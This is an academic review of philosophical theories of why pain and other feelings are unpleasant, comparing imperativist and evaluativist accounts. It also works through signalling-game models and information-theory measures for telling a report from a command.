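Martínez replies that the usual definitions of transparency assume that all content is descriptive. He calls an experience imperatively transparent if introspection reveals only what belongs to its imperative content. Someone attending to a toothache would then find only a damaged tooth, presented as something to fix. "To be fixed" isn't a feature of the tooth, but Martínez argues that pain can include this demand and still be transparent if seeing can include a commitment to the existence of what is seen. Someone who sees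 a tree takes it to be really there, and this isn't a further feature of the tree, like its height.

Martínez then accuses reflexive imperativists of treating what a sensation is about as a quality of the sensation, a mistake G. E. Moore identified in 1903. This is like explaining how the sky looks by saying that the experience of it is mentally blue. Intentionalists had hoped to explain feelings by their relation to something else, and Martínez thinks that a content referring only to the experience itself is technically intentionalist but gives up that aim.

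His definition explains how pain could be transparent, but whether it is transparent depends on what people find when they attend to their pain. Barlassina describes unpleasantness as a felt inclination to be rid of the experience, while Martínez describes a compulsion to fix something wrong with the body. Each description suits its author's theory, and there is no obvious way to check which is accurate. Martínez also claims only that painfulness is *mostly* transparent, since he allows that content may not capture everything about how an experience feels. A critic could therefore argue that content leaves out part of the hurting.

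### How a state could come to command its own end

An imperativist also needs a metasemantics, a theory of what gives a state its content. Many philosophers appeal to biological function. On the simple version Barlassina and Hayward sketch, a command has the content C if and only if its biological function is to bring about C. Hunger has the content "Eat!" because its function is to get the animal to eat. An unpleasant experience would have the content "Less of me!" if part of it had the function of reducing that experience.

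Martínez doubts that evolution would have given anything this function. He compares it to the "Ultimate Machine" that Marvin Minsky invented and Claude Shannon built, which, when switched on, only switched itself off. Barlassina and Hayward say that reflexive commands brought whatever advantage pleasant and unpleasant feelings did, since on their theory the feelings depend on the commands. Martínez finds this nearly circular, because an imperativist who proposed any other content could say the same. He thinks ending a pain helps an animal survive only when it helps the body, for example by letting tissue heal, so the function is to protect the body and the command is about the body.

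Barlassina and Hayward say a command about the experience itself might have had the advantage of helping animals learn. An animal can't have inborn instructions for every possible injury, so when it injures an ankle, it has to try different ways of walking and sleeping, keep the ones that hurt least, and use them again after a similar injury. Unpleasantness serves as a punishment in this process, and they argue that no command about a particular movement is general enough to do the same. Martínez answers that "Avoid that bodily harm!" is just as general and states the aim more directly.

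That answer works well for pain but not for misery or grief, where there may be no bodily harm to avoid. First-order imperativists need a different command for each kind of feeling, whereas "Less of me!" fits them all. Barlassina admits in *Valence* that he remains puzzled about why we evolved to have pleasant and unpleasant feelings at all. Martínez accepts that a different theory of content might allow commands that refer to themselves. The two have since argued jointly that unpleasantness carries more information about behaviour than about the world, which would support imperativism but not favour either of their versions.

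### A command backed by what the person cares about

In *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence*, Antti Kauppinen (2020) tries to extend Martínez's approach to all affect. On his view, a pleasant or unpleasant experience contains a description and a command that refers back to that description. For example, a hiker's fear of a bear describes the bear as about to do something she really wouldn't like, and commands her to prevent this sort of situation by seeking safety. The command has authority for her because she already cares about not getting hurt. An experience is negative if it commands the person having it to prevent the sort of thing it describes, and positive if it commands them to bring about more of it.

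This solves the problem about agonising hunger. The hunger describes a lack of nourishment and commands the person to end that lack, so it is negative even though she ends the lack by getting more food. Kauppinen accepts that mild thirst is mildly unpleasant. He has more trouble with depression, which he suggests may represent a person's efforts as pointless and command her to stop making them. That is close to the command to do nothing, which Barlassina and Hayward had already rejected.

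He also rejects Klein and Martínez's explanation of intensity by how commands rank one another, because he doubts that the experiences of very simple creatures contain commands that refer to other commands. He thinks a command is more forceful if it requires a greater sacrifice. "Hold the line at any cost!" ranks holding the line with every soldier dead above a retreat in which nobody is hurt, while an order to hold the line at the cost of some soldiers, but not nearly all, ranks the retreat higher. A more intense pain likewise commands the sufferer to give up more of the other things she values.

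Kauppinen explains separately why people take painkillers. A toothache only directs the sufferer to get the tooth fixed. But she also has a general concern to avoid unpleasant experiences, so she is displeased to be having one, and this displeasure commands her to end the experience.

Kauppinen treats unpleasant tastes more simply, since he allows their commands to be about sensations. He describes a first enjoyable taste of spicy food as a fiery sensation together with a command to have more sensations like it. An unpleasant pepper burn would likewise include a command to have fewer such sensations, which would lead directly to drinking milk. But Barlassina and Hayward define first-order commands as commands that concern nothing mental, so Kauppinen's theory is first-order for ankle pain but not for tastes.

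### Where the versions disagree

Kauppinen imagines that the frightened hiker could take a pill that removes fear. He thinks fear directs her to flee and gives her no motivation to take the pill. He argues that if reflexive imperativists were right, she should prefer the pill whenever she believed it would end her fear more effectively than running.

Barlassina's account of unpleasant desires suggests a reply. An unpleasant desire for water contains the commands "Drink water!" and "Less of me!" Drinking satisfies both, whereas suppressing the desire would satisfy only the second. Likewise, running from the bear gets the hiker away from danger and reduces her fear. On this account, she should feel some pull towards the pill but a stronger one towards running. Her running therefore can't show whether unpleasantness is a command about the body or about the experience itself.

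Grief is a better test because the mourner can't obey a command about the world, which would be to bring back the person she has lost, but a drug might dull her grief. Reflexive imperativists should expect her to feel some inclination to take it. Kauppinen says that grief makes people want the dead person back, and that some who believe in communicating with the dead go to seances. Reflexive imperativists can say that loyalty outweighs the wish to feel better, but Kauppinen's description seems closer to what most mourners want. Most people with a headache, however, want the pain gone and rarely think about the state of their heads.

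Desires are harder for first-order imperativists to explain. In one of Barlassina's examples, a hungry woman admires a cake in a shop, realises she has left her wallet at home, and finds her desire for the cake unpleasant. In another, a guitarist driving to a concert finds her desire to play extremely pleasant. Each desire directs its owner towards something she doesn't yet have, so the commands about the world look alike. Barlassina attributes the difference in pleasantness to a command about the experience itself, "Less of me!" for the first desire and "More of me!" for the second. Kauppinen could say that the hungry woman's experience describes missing out on the cake, while the guitarist's describes a concert that is about to happen. He would then need a way to tell what a desire describes without first checking whether it is pleasant.

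The theories would differ most clearly over someone who had no general concern to avoid unpleasant experiences. On Kauppinen's account, a toothache could still make her want to see a dentist but wouldn't by itself make her want a painkiller. Barlassina and Hayward would expect her to want one anyway. Kauppinen thinks nearly everyone has this concern, so such a person would be hard to find.

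## Evaluativism, on which unpleasant states represent something as bad

Evaluativists agree with Martínez that a pain hurts because of its content, and that this content concerns the body. But they think the content describes the body, so it can be false. According to Bain's *Evaluativist Accounts of Pain's Unpleasantness*, a person is in pain when she has an experience that represents a certain condition of her body, and the pain is unpleasant when the same experience also represents that condition, rather than the pain itself, as bad for her. Michael Tye, Brian Cutter and Bennett Helm hold versions of this view.

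### Damage and badness

Damage can leave a person better off, as when a surgeon cuts healthy tissue to remove a tumour. Cutter and Tye define the badness of a bodily condition as its aptness to harm, meaning its tendency to stop the body from doing what natural selection shaped it to do. This tendency depends partly on the surroundings, since the same cut is worse in a place full of bacteria than in a clean room.

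Martínez quotes an evaluativist formula for the content of pain in a blog post, *Tye's new take on pain*. Roughly, a person A's pain represents that there is a bodily disturbance of type *d* in location *l*, and that *d* is bad for A to degree *x*. The disturbance and its location account for the sensory side of the pain, and the badness accounts for its unpleasantness. Suppose someone had a painful ankle yesterday and today, on morphine, feels the same pain without the unpleasantness. On this view, both experiences represent the same disturbance in the same place, but only yesterday's represents it as bad.

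Cutter and Tye arrived at this formula by elimination. As Bain explains, their theory of content allows two pains to represent the same type of disturbance, with the same shape and location, and still differ in unpleasantness. An intentionalist therefore needs some further content to explain the difference. Evaluativists can also explain intensity simply, because badness comes in degrees. They can say that a more intense pain represents a disturbance as worse, just as one wall can look brighter than another. Klein and Martínez instead have to compare how commands rank possible worlds.

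In *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (2012), Bain discusses Henry Beecher's study of soldiers in hospital after the Anzio landings of 1944. Beecher reported that they felt less pain, and less unpleasant pain, than civilians with similar injuries, and he suspected this was because their wounds had got them away from the battlefield. If so, an evaluativist can say that the soldiers' good opinion of their wounds made the wounds seem less bad in experience. But Wall and Melzack are sceptical of Beecher's explanation, because pain is often delayed after ordinary injuries too, including ones that people are unhappy about.

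Evaluativists also have trouble distinguishing damage from badness. If a damaged foot is just a foot in a state apt to harm its owner, then representing the damage already represents the badness that the evaluative content was supposed to add. Cutter and Tye sometimes suggest that the sensory content covers only particular injuries, such as burns or cuts. Bain replies that this leaves it unclear what all pains have in common. He admits that evaluativists, himself included, often use "bodily disturbance" as a placeholder for an account they haven't yet given.

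### How an experience could represent badness

Cutter and Tye also need to explain how a pain gets its evaluative content. On their tracking theory, an experience represents that p if, in the conditions for which natural selection designed the system, people have the experience when and only when p, and because p.

Martínez objects with the example of Fred, who is on morphine and feels an injury without finding it unpleasant. Fred's experience represents the disturbance correctly but misrepresents how bad it is. On the tracking theory, he must therefore be in the right conditions for representing disturbances but the wrong ones for representing badness. But our ancestors presumably evolved to detect injuries because injuries were usually harmful, so the same conditions are right for representing both.

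In the comments under the post, the philosopher Adam Pautz raises a different problem, about the word "because". Suppose a machine beeps at red things in a place where all red things happen to be radioactive. It would still beep at a red object if someone removed its radioactive material, so it beeps because the object is red. Similarly, the nervous system responds to a cut in the same way whether or not that cut is harmful. Pautz accepts that species evolved to respond to cuts because cuts are usually harmful. But the tracking theory requires harmfulness to explain each particular response, and he denies that it does.

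Bain points out that evaluativists can adopt another theory of content. Carruthers does this and applies it to everything that feels good or bad.

### Carruthers's argument from fitness to content

In *On Valence*, Carruthers begins with appraisal, a process that assesses the value of a thing or event, often automatically and unconsciously. Most pains, emotions, moods and felt desires result from appraisals. In fear, the process responds to the outside world. In hunger, it also responds to the state of the body, and in pain, nearly all its input comes from the body.

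Carruthers argues that appraisals are sensitive to what helped or harmed our ancestors' biological fitness. Natural selection has fixed the value of some things, such as tissue damage, nausea, and food when an animal is hungry. Other things acquire value by association. Someone who wakes up vomiting after eating chicken salad may find the thought of chicken unbearable for weeks. Psychologists call this the Garcia effect, after John Garcia, who in 1955 worked with colleagues to produce an aversion to saccharin using gamma radiation.

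One result of an appraisal is valence, which Carruthers takes to be a non-conceptual representation of how good or bad something is. He compares it to the sense of approximate number. People and many animals can tell that one group is larger than another without a concept of number, and he thinks one thing can likewise seem worse than another to an animal with no concept of badness. Positive and negative valence are separate magnitudes, but an animal can weigh them against each other.

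Valence affects choice and learning. A person deciding what to eat imagines the options and generally picks the one with the highest overall valence, unless it conflicts with her other goals. If she eats an apple, the difference between the expected and actual valence acts as an error signal, which raises the value she has stored for apples if she enjoyed it more than she expected and lowers it if she enjoyed it less. Carruthers argues that choosing and learning in this way is adaptive only because valence carries information about what is good or bad for the animal.

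Carruthers then appeals to two theories of content. Nicholas Shea holds that a signal represents what it carries information about if carrying that information explains how the signal's role became stable. Robert Rupert asks instead whether carrying the information explains why the signal has the role it does in the computations that guide decisions and action. Carruthers thinks both theories imply that valence represents adaptive value.

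This argument seems to avoid Pautz's objection, at least if it relies on Shea. It needs only a general explanation of why animals came to have the system, which Pautz accepts, and not an explanation of each response. It also allows for mistakes. The saccharin hadn't made Garcia's animals ill, so on Carruthers's theory their aversion to it represented something harmless as bad.

The argument so far doesn't rule out a command. Carruthers allows that valence might be what Ruth Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation, a state that both reports and commands. But he thinks imperativists have to show why the command is needed, and he argues separately, on grounds of parsimony, attention and brain regions, that it isn't.

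### Urges and unpleasantness as effects of one appraisal

A hiker who meets a bear has an urge to get away and also feels bad. If we extend Martínez's theory to fear, the bad feeling consists in a command to get away. Carruthers objects that the urge and the bad feeling are two effects of the same appraisal. Appraising the bear as dangerous makes the hiker's heart beat faster, activates motor plans for running or freezing, and produces negative valence. The motor plans don't depend on the valence, at least initially, and the valence doesn't depend on the motor plans. He concludes that first-order imperativists have identified unpleasantness with the wrong effect of the appraisal.

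Carruthers takes this picture partly from Joseph LeDoux's work on emotion. He also cites findings by Kent Berridge and others that motivation and enjoyment can each occur without the other. An animal can be motivated to do something without enjoying it or expecting to, and it can enjoy a sugar solution without being motivated to seek it out. Carruthers accepts that urges and valence affect each other later. For example, suppressing an urge takes effort, which feels unpleasant.

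These findings are good evidence that unpleasantness isn't the same as an urge to run. They are weaker evidence against Martínez, because the command he describes, to end the bodily damage, isn't a motor plan. Someone could carry it out by resting, putting on a bandage or phoning a doctor. Carruthers describes reflexive imperativism as treating valence as a general version of these urges, a command to do *something* to end the experience. Martínez could likewise say that valence is a general command to do something about the body or the bear, and that the motor plans are more specific commands that accompany it.

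The common-cause claim is less of a problem for Klein, since he already separates the command to protect an ankle from the suffering. Carruthers even says that pain directly activates motor plans for nursing and protecting the part that hurts. But Klein's commands are supposed to leave the sufferer room to plan, so they can't simply be these motor plans.

### Moods, sadists and harmless pains

Barlassina and Hayward argue that some moods are unpleasant without being about anything, which would leave an evaluativist with nothing for the mood to represent as bad. Carruthers replies that even a mood with no obvious cause is about the world in general. A depressed person, for example, gets little pleasure from a blue sky or a bank of azaleas. Because an absence of pleasure isn't in itself unpleasant, Carruthers adds that she also appraises her own reaction. She knows that azaleas normally bring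 her joy, and it seems bad to her that they don't now. Her listless body may seem bad to her too.

This plausibly describes some depression, but it makes the unpleasantness depend on her registering what she is missing. Very young children may feel miserable without registering that anything is missing. Carruthers also mentions a simpler idea, from Eldar and colleagues, that moods reflect a general appraisal of the opportunities in the current environment. On that account, a low mood could represent the person's prospects as poor even if she never noticed her lack of joy.

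Barlassina and Hayward also appealed to Ploner's stroke patient, who reported an unpleasant feeling that he could barely describe. Carruthers points out that their quotation omits the part of the original report that places the feeling "somewhere between fingertip and shoulder". That location is vague, but it is still in the body, so an evaluativist can say that the patient's experience represented something bad in his arm.

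Another objection is that people can represent the same thing as bad and feel differently about it. A trainee doctor finds the sight of a serious injury unpleasant and an experienced doctor doesn't, although both know the injury is bad. Carruthers answers that both doctors apply the concept of badness, but only the trainee also represents the injury non-conceptually as bad, because the experienced doctor has got used to blood. An evaluativist can say something similar about a sadist who enjoys looking at the wound. He knows it is bad for the victim, but it seems good to him non-conceptually.

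The sadist is a harder case for Carruthers than the doctors, because it isn't obvious what adaptive value another person's wound has for the sadist. Carruthers could say that the sadist has learned to associate injuries with something that was valuable, such as power over others, or that the sadist's pleasure misrepresents the wound. Both answers are possible, but if an evaluativist can always give one or the other, few pleasures could count against the theory.

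Barlassina also describes a man whose mouth is still numb after a visit to the dentist, and who sees in the mirror that his teeth are badly damaged. The sight doesn't feel unpleasant. Carruthers says that the man sees misaligned teeth, which implies damage, and that no evaluativist would identify seeing this with negative valence. That is reasonable, but evaluativists then need to explain which representations of badness feel bad. *Towards Affective-Evaluativism* accepts that unpleasant pains have evaluative content but argues that this content isn't enough to make them unpleasant.

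Carruthers has a better answer to Barlassina's example of the hungry woman who can't buy the cake she wants. The cake seems good to her, and not being able to have it seems bad. She makes two appraisals, so we don't need to posit a command about the desire itself. He gives the same kind of answer to Barlassina's case of a saint who is ashamed of feeling proud. The saint's achievement seems good to him, but his pride in it seems like a betrayal of what he stands for.

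Evaluativism must also explain pains that the sufferer knows are harmless, such as the burn of a hot pepper. Bain argues in *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* that something can seem bad to a person who doesn't believe that it is. Someone with a phobia may know that a spider can't hurt her and still be afraid, because her situation seems dangerous. In the same way, an amputee's missing foot can seem to be in a bad state, even though he knows it isn't there. Likewise, a straight stick half under water still looks bent to someone who can feel that it is straight.

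Beliefs do affect valence, so the comparison with the stick is imperfect. Carruthers cites studies in which wine tasted better to people who expected it to be good, and others in which pain was milder for people who expected it to be mild. An evaluativist can say that beliefs strengthen or weaken valence but don't always eliminate it. She would still have to explain why knowing that a pepper is harmless does so little to make the burn less unpleasant.

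### Chronic pain and evaluation without representation

De Luca-Noronha and de Souza Campos (2025), in *Expanding Evaluativism*, want to keep Bain's idea that pain involves an evaluation, but think his version works only for simple cases of acute pain. Someone who has cut her finger can say where it hurts and decide what to do about it, but people with chronic pain often can't do either. For example, one patient described the headaches as a chess-playing demon who always had another move.

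They support this with a meta-analysis by Horsburgh and colleagues (2024) on how people perceive the insides of their bodies. Researchers often measure this by asking people to count their own heartbeats and comparing the count with the true number. People with chronic pain were less accurate, although they reported being very aware of their bodies. De Luca-Noronha and de Souza Campos infer that these patients receive too many bodily signals to make sense of, and that such pain gives them no reason to act one way or another.

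Their alternative, "primitive evaluativism", treats the evaluation as valence that marks a bodily state as one to get out of, without representing it as bad. In acute pain, this mark usually comes with a clear location and an action to take, such as pulling a hand away. In chronic pain, the mark persists when nothing the person does helps, so it only keeps her alert.

This describes well how chronic pain differs from the pain of a cut finger, but it isn't a strong objection to Bain. He calls his view cognitivist because it implies that pains can be accurate or inaccurate, which they can be even if the sufferer has no control over them. A chronic pain could represent someone's back, vaguely and wrongly, as in a bad state. The heartbeat studies concern how accurately people perceive their bodies, and people who do so inaccurately may still be representing them.

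Removing representation also brings their view close to imperativism. They describe valence as a marker of "more of this" or "less of this" and illustrate it with Klein's idea of a bodily imperative. Their view would therefore count as a form of imperativism on Martínez and Barlassina's definitions. Carruthers's theory would suit evaluativists who want to avoid that result, because it holds that valence represents something as bad without requiring concepts or conscious judgement.

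## Signalling games and the difference between a report and a command

Whether a mark of "less of this" is a command depends on what makes something a command outside language. English grammar distinguishes "The door is closed" from "Close the door!", but a nerve signal has no grammar. Philosophers looking for another test have turned to signalling games. In these models, a sender responds to a state of the world with a signal, a receiver responds to the signal with an act, and payoffs depend on the state and the act.

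### Lewis's game

David Lewis introduced the model in *Convention* (1969), partly to answer W. V. Quine, who had attacked the idea that words have their meanings by convention. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, explain it with Lewis's example of a lantern code from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British army is coming, but he can only hang lanterns in the tower. Paul Revere, who can prepare the defences, sees only the lanterns. The code is one lantern if the British come by land and two if by sea.

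Suppose that the two routes are equally likely, and that both men get a payoff of 1 if the defences match the attack and 0 if they don't:

| State | Revere prepares for a land attack | Revere prepares for a sea attack |
|---|---|---|
| The British come by land | 1 | 0 |
| The British come by sea | 0 | 1 |

The sexton follows a rule that assigns a number of lanterns to each state, and Revere follows a rule that assigns an act to each number of lanterns. Lewis called such a pair of rules a signalling system if it ensures that Revere always prepares correctly. This game has two signalling systems, and the code is a convention because the other one, "two if by land, one if by sea", would work just as well.

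A signalling system is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither man can do better by changing his own rule alone. There are other equilibria, however. If the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always prepares for a land attack, they are right half the time, and neither can improve on this alone. This equilibrium is less stable than a signalling system. Because Revere is ignoring the lanterns, the sexton could start hanging two for a sea attack without doing worse, and Revere would then have a reason to look at them. A signalling system is a strict equilibrium, which means that either man would do worse if he alone changed his rule.

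Lewis assumed that the sender and receiver mostly want the same acts in the same states. A sexton who favoured the British would have no reason to hang informative lanterns. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a computer search of hundreds of thousands of three-state games, in which the players' level of common interest strongly predicted whether the game could sustain informative signals. In all the games below, both players receive the same payoff.

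### Evolution and learning in place of rational choice

Lewis's players are rational and know a good deal about each other, so his model presupposes thoughts that have content and can't explain how they come to have it. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that natural selection could replace the players' reasoning.

Suppose there is a population of senders and a population of receivers, and each individual is born with a fixed rule. Those whose rules earn higher payoffs have more offspring. In the standard model, the replicator dynamics, the share *x* of senders with a given rule changes at the rate *x*(*u* − *ū*), where *u* is that rule's payoff and *ū* is the average payoff among senders. The same equation applies to receivers. If slightly more senders happen to use one lantern for land than for sea, receivers who respond to one lantern by preparing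 for a land attack do slightly better and become more common. Senders who use one lantern for land then do better still. The populations end up with a code that nobody chose and nobody needs to understand.

According to Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, this almost always happens when there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. It is less certain in other games. If one state is much more common than the other, a receiver who always prepares for the common one is usually right, so signals add little. With three states, a population can get stuck with signals that distinguish only some of them. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, cites numerical trials of a three-state game in which just under 5 per cent of starting points did not lead to a signalling system.

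Individuals can also learn a code by trial and error. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, describes a simple learning model that uses urns. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball for each act. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on it. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act on the ball. They put both balls back, and each adds another ball of the kind just drawn if the act was right, or nothing if it was wrong. For example, after a first success with one lantern in the land state, the sender's land urn has two "one lantern" balls and one "two lanterns" ball, so the chance of one lantern the next time the British come by land rises from a half to two thirds.

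Neither process requires beliefs or intentions, so the model can apply to vervet monkeys, bacteria and, perhaps, parts of a single body.

### Why the basic signal is both a report and a command

Once the lantern code is in place, one lantern correlates with both a land attack and preparation for one. We could translate the signal as "The British are coming by land" or as "Prepare for a land attack!" The payoffs, the two rules and their history are the same under either translation.

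Skyrms measured the information a signal carries by how much it changes probabilities. Godfrey-Smith (2012) explains in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* that a signal's informational content is a list with an entry for each state. Each entry is the base-2 logarithm of a ratio, the state's probability given the signal divided by its probability without it. One lantern raises the probability of a land attack from a half to 1, so the entry for that state is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Skyrms measured information about acts in the same way, and because one lantern also raises the probability that Revere prepares for a land attack from a half to 1, the entry for that act is also 1 bit.

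Godfrey-Smith doubts that the receiver gets information about acts from the signal. There would be no point in informing Revere that he has become more likely to prepare for a land attack. He thinks it is better to say that simple signals like this one have imperative content, such as "Do X!" His objection shows that a correlation between a signal and an act isn't enough to make the signal a command. An observer could use the lanterns to predict both what Revere will do and where the British will land, but only Revere acts on them.

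Several philosophers have accepted that the basic signal is both a report and a command. William Harms says that it has "primitive content", because it both tracks a state and motivates an act. In Millikan's terms, it is a pushmi-pullyu representation. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, says that the signals in Lewis's games seem to be hybrids of assertions and directives. If pain were like this, imperativists and their opponents would each be half right. A philosopher who defends a purely imperative or purely descriptive account of pain needs a richer game, in which a signal can have one kind of content without the other.

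### Who has to work out what to do

Lewis suggested that the difference depends on which player has discretion. Suppose the sexton simply hangs the lantern that matches what he sees, and Revere has to combine this with what he knows about his troops and the roads before deciding what to do. Lewis would call the lantern a "signal-that", or report. If instead the sexton weighs the whole situation and Revere rides off as soon as he sees the light, it is a "signal-to", or command. If either description fits, the signal is neutral. Harms adds that reports leave the receiver with work to do because a report usually has to be combined with others before it determines the best act.

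Huttegger suggests reading the vervet monkeys' alarm call for a leopard as a command, because they run up trees as soon as they hear it. He suggests reading their call for a snake as a report, because they stand on their hind legs and look around, then decide what to do next. But a critic could also read the snake call as the command "Stand up and look around!", since the monkeys' first response to it is as uniform as their response to the leopard call.

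California ground squirrels are a better example. Their two alarm calls correspond most consistently to how quickly the other squirrels have to react. One call seems to be for birds of prey and the other for predators on the ground, but the squirrels sometimes give the "bird" call for a ground predator that is already close and the "ground" call for a bird that is still far away. Because of this link to urgency, Huttegger reads the urgent call as a command and the other as a report. In the Taï forest, an alpha male chimpanzee called Brutus sometimes drummed on trees. When he drummed twice on the same tree, his group rested for about an hour. When he drummed on one tree and then another, the group changed course and travelled in the direction between the two trees. It is hard to say what Brutus could have been reporting, other than his own decision.

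Huttegger builds Lewis's test into the game by letting each player choose whether to deliberate. Deliberation here means any processing of information that leads to an output, so even a cell could do it. In the first state, the players get a payoff only if the sender deliberates, the receiver doesn't, and the receiver performs the first act. In the second state, they get one only if the receiver deliberates, the sender doesn't, and the receiver performs the second act. Each player has sixteen strategies, and the game has 54 Nash equilibria in which the players don't randomise. Only two are strict, and in both the players use a signalling system and only the required player deliberates in each state. Every simulated population reached one of these two equilibria, with about half reaching each. By Lewis's test, the signal for the first state in these equilibria is a command and the signal for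 the second is a report.

In a second version, Huttegger gives the players half the payoff if the wrong player deliberates but the receiver still performs the right act. Populations then reached each of the two best arrangements about 40 per cent of the time. In the rest, one player ended up always deliberating and the other never did, so the signals were either all commands or all reports.

These results show that a population can evolve an efficient division of labour, but not that this division makes a signal a command, a claim Huttegger takes from Lewis. Franke objects that linguists identify imperatives without checking who deliberated. Chen replies that this doesn't straightforwardly apply to animal signals, which Huttegger also meant to cover, and an account of pain could use the same reply. Kevin Zollman's objection is harder to avoid. In Huttegger's best arrangements, each signal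 settles both what the world is like and what the receiver does, whereas intuitively a report should settle only the first and a command only the second.

### One message and two receivers

Zollman (2011) added a second receiver to get this asymmetry. Chen describes his game as having two states, two messages and two acts, with receivers who have to act differently from each other. Suppose two deckhands have to take opposite sides of a boat. When the wind is from the east, the first should go left and the second right, and when it is from the west, they should swap. The captain can send each a separate message.

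She could call "East!" or "West!" to both of them and leave each to work out which side to take. The message identifies the state but not the act, because the same word sends one deckhand left and the other right. Zollman counts this as a system of reports. She could instead call "Left!" to one deckhand and "Right!" to the other. Each message specifies the act but leaves the state open, because one of the deckhands hears "Left!" whichever way the wind is blowing. Zollman counts this as a system of commands.

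This matches the intuition well, but it depends on averaging over the two receivers. Someone who knows that the first deckhand heard "Left!" can work out that the wind is from the east. With only one deckhand, the asymmetry would disappear. Applying Zollman's idea to a signal inside the body therefore requires several receivers, or something else that varies in the same way.

Chen points out that reports and commands never occur together in Zollman's best arrangements, whereas people use both. Chen's own game has one receiver. Each state has three components, A, B and C, each with two equally likely values. The sender sees A and B, only the receiver sees C, and each message has two parts. The right act depends on B alone if A has its first value, and on both B and C if A has its second.

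In the arrangements that interest Chen, one part of the message tracks A and the other tracks B. Chen interprets the first part as marking a command when it signals that C is irrelevant, because the receiver can then act on the message at once, and as marking a report when it signals that C matters, because the receiver then has to look at C before acting. Simulated players could learn this arrangement, but about two thirds of those who learned one of the game's best strict equilibria learned a code in which one of the two parts of the message had no fixed meaning of its own.

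Chen accepts that one could instead interpret the marker as a report about A. Another difficulty is that the second part of the message in Chen's game tracks something that is already the case, whichever marker goes with it. "The door is closed" and "Close the door!" concern the same state of affairs, but we use the order to get someone to bring it about. The game therefore models a message that is enough to act on, which is only part of what we normally mean by a command.

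### Diverse states and diverse acts

Klein and Martínez's test needs only one receiver. In *Pain signals are predominantly imperative* (2016), they apply Lewis's model to pain as a signal within the organism. They count a signal as a command if its causes are diverse but call for the same response, as with itch. In Klein's later summary, a signal is a report if it goes with a fairly unified state and the best response varies with the circumstances. By this test, seeing a tree is a report, because the best response depends on whether someone wants shade, fruit or firewood.

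Information theory offers a way to measure diversity. The entropy H of a variable is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The entropy of *n* equally likely possibilities is log₂ *n* bits. A fair coin therefore has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has an entropy of 3 bits. In a game with three equally likely states, each calling for its own act, Martínez calculates that the players need to transmit log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, to be right every time.

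The mutual information between two variables is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;Y) also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The following two games are examples invented for this report. In Game A, an animal's leg is in one of eight equally likely conditions. Four of them (burned, cut, sprained or frostbitten) call for the act "protect", and the other four (warm, cool, wet or dusty) call for "carry on". A sensor's signal is on for the four harmful conditions and off for the rest, and the animal protects its leg if and only if the signal is on. The signal reduces uncertainty about the leg's condition from 3 bits to 2, since four possibilities remain, and uncertainty about the act from 1 bit to 0.

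Game B reverses the roles. A harbour lamp is on at high tide and off at low tide, and the two tides are equally likely. A fisherman has one of four jobs to do that day, also equally likely and unrelated to the tide, and he does each job differently at high and low tide. This gives two states and eight acts. The lamp reduces uncertainty about the tide from 1 bit to 0, and uncertainty about the fisherman's act from 3 bits to 2.

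| | Game A: state | Game A: act | Game B: state | Game B: act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty without the signal | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Uncertainty with the signal | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Mutual information with the signal | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Share of uncertainty removed | one third | all | all | one third |

By Klein and Martínez's test, the signal in Game A is a command and the lamp in Game B is a report. They differ in the share of uncertainty that the signal removes, which is I(M;S)/H(S) for states and I(M;A)/H(A) for acts, where M is the signal, S the state and A the act. Mutual information alone can't distinguish them because it is 1 bit in every column.

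### Why the number of bits can't identify a command

This doesn't depend on the numbers in the two games. Suppose the sender follows a fixed rule without error, so the signal M is a function of the state S.

1. By definition, I(M;S) = H(M) − H(M|S).
2. Someone who knows the state also knows the signal, so H(M|S) = 0, and therefore I(M;S) = H(M).
3. For any act A, I(M;A) = H(M) − H(M|A). Entropy is never negative, so I(M;A) can't be greater than H(M), and therefore can't be greater than I(M;S).

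A signal from such a sender never carries more bits about the act than about the state. It carries the same number about both if an observer could always work out the signal from the act, as in both constructed games. Otherwise it carries fewer about the act, as in Chen's game. There, a message with the command marker reduces uncertainty about the state from 3 bits to 1 and uncertainty about the act from 1 bit to 0. It therefore carries 2 bits about the state and 1 about the act, even though it removes only two thirds of the uncertainty about the state and all of the uncertainty about the act.

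The proof is a problem for anyone who, like Martínez and Barlassina, measures informativeness by mutual information and calls a mental state imperative if it is more informative about behaviour than about the world. If informativeness is measured by the number of bits, no signal from a sender with a fixed rule counts as imperative. There are two ways to avoid this result while still counting bits, but neither is entirely satisfactory.

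One way is to let the sender be unreliable. If the sensor in Game A turned on at random half the time, whatever the state of the leg, and the animal still obeyed it, the signal would carry no information about the leg and 1 bit about the act. It would be a perfect command by this measure, but useless to the animal, which would do no better than by tossing a coin.

The other way to make a signal carry more information about the act than about the state is to let it depend on something that doesn't count as part of the state. Suppose an animal's leg is injured half the time and, independently, a predator is chasing the animal half the time. The signal is on only when the leg is injured and the animal is safe, and the animal protects its leg only when the signal is on. The signal is on a quarter of the time, so its entropy is about 0.81 bits. It carries 0.81 bits about the act but only about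 0.31 bits about the leg, so it counts as a command. But if "the state" also includes whether a predator is chasing the animal, the signal carries 0.81 bits about the state as well, and the asymmetry disappears. Zollman's commands work in the same way. "Left!" carries no information about the wind when averaged over the deckhands, but it carries one bit about the combination of the wind and which deckhand heard it.

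A philosopher can reasonably leave something out of the state. If she is asking whether pain describes the body, for example, she has a reason to include only the body's condition. But she has to choose the variable for that reason, and not because it makes pain count as a command.

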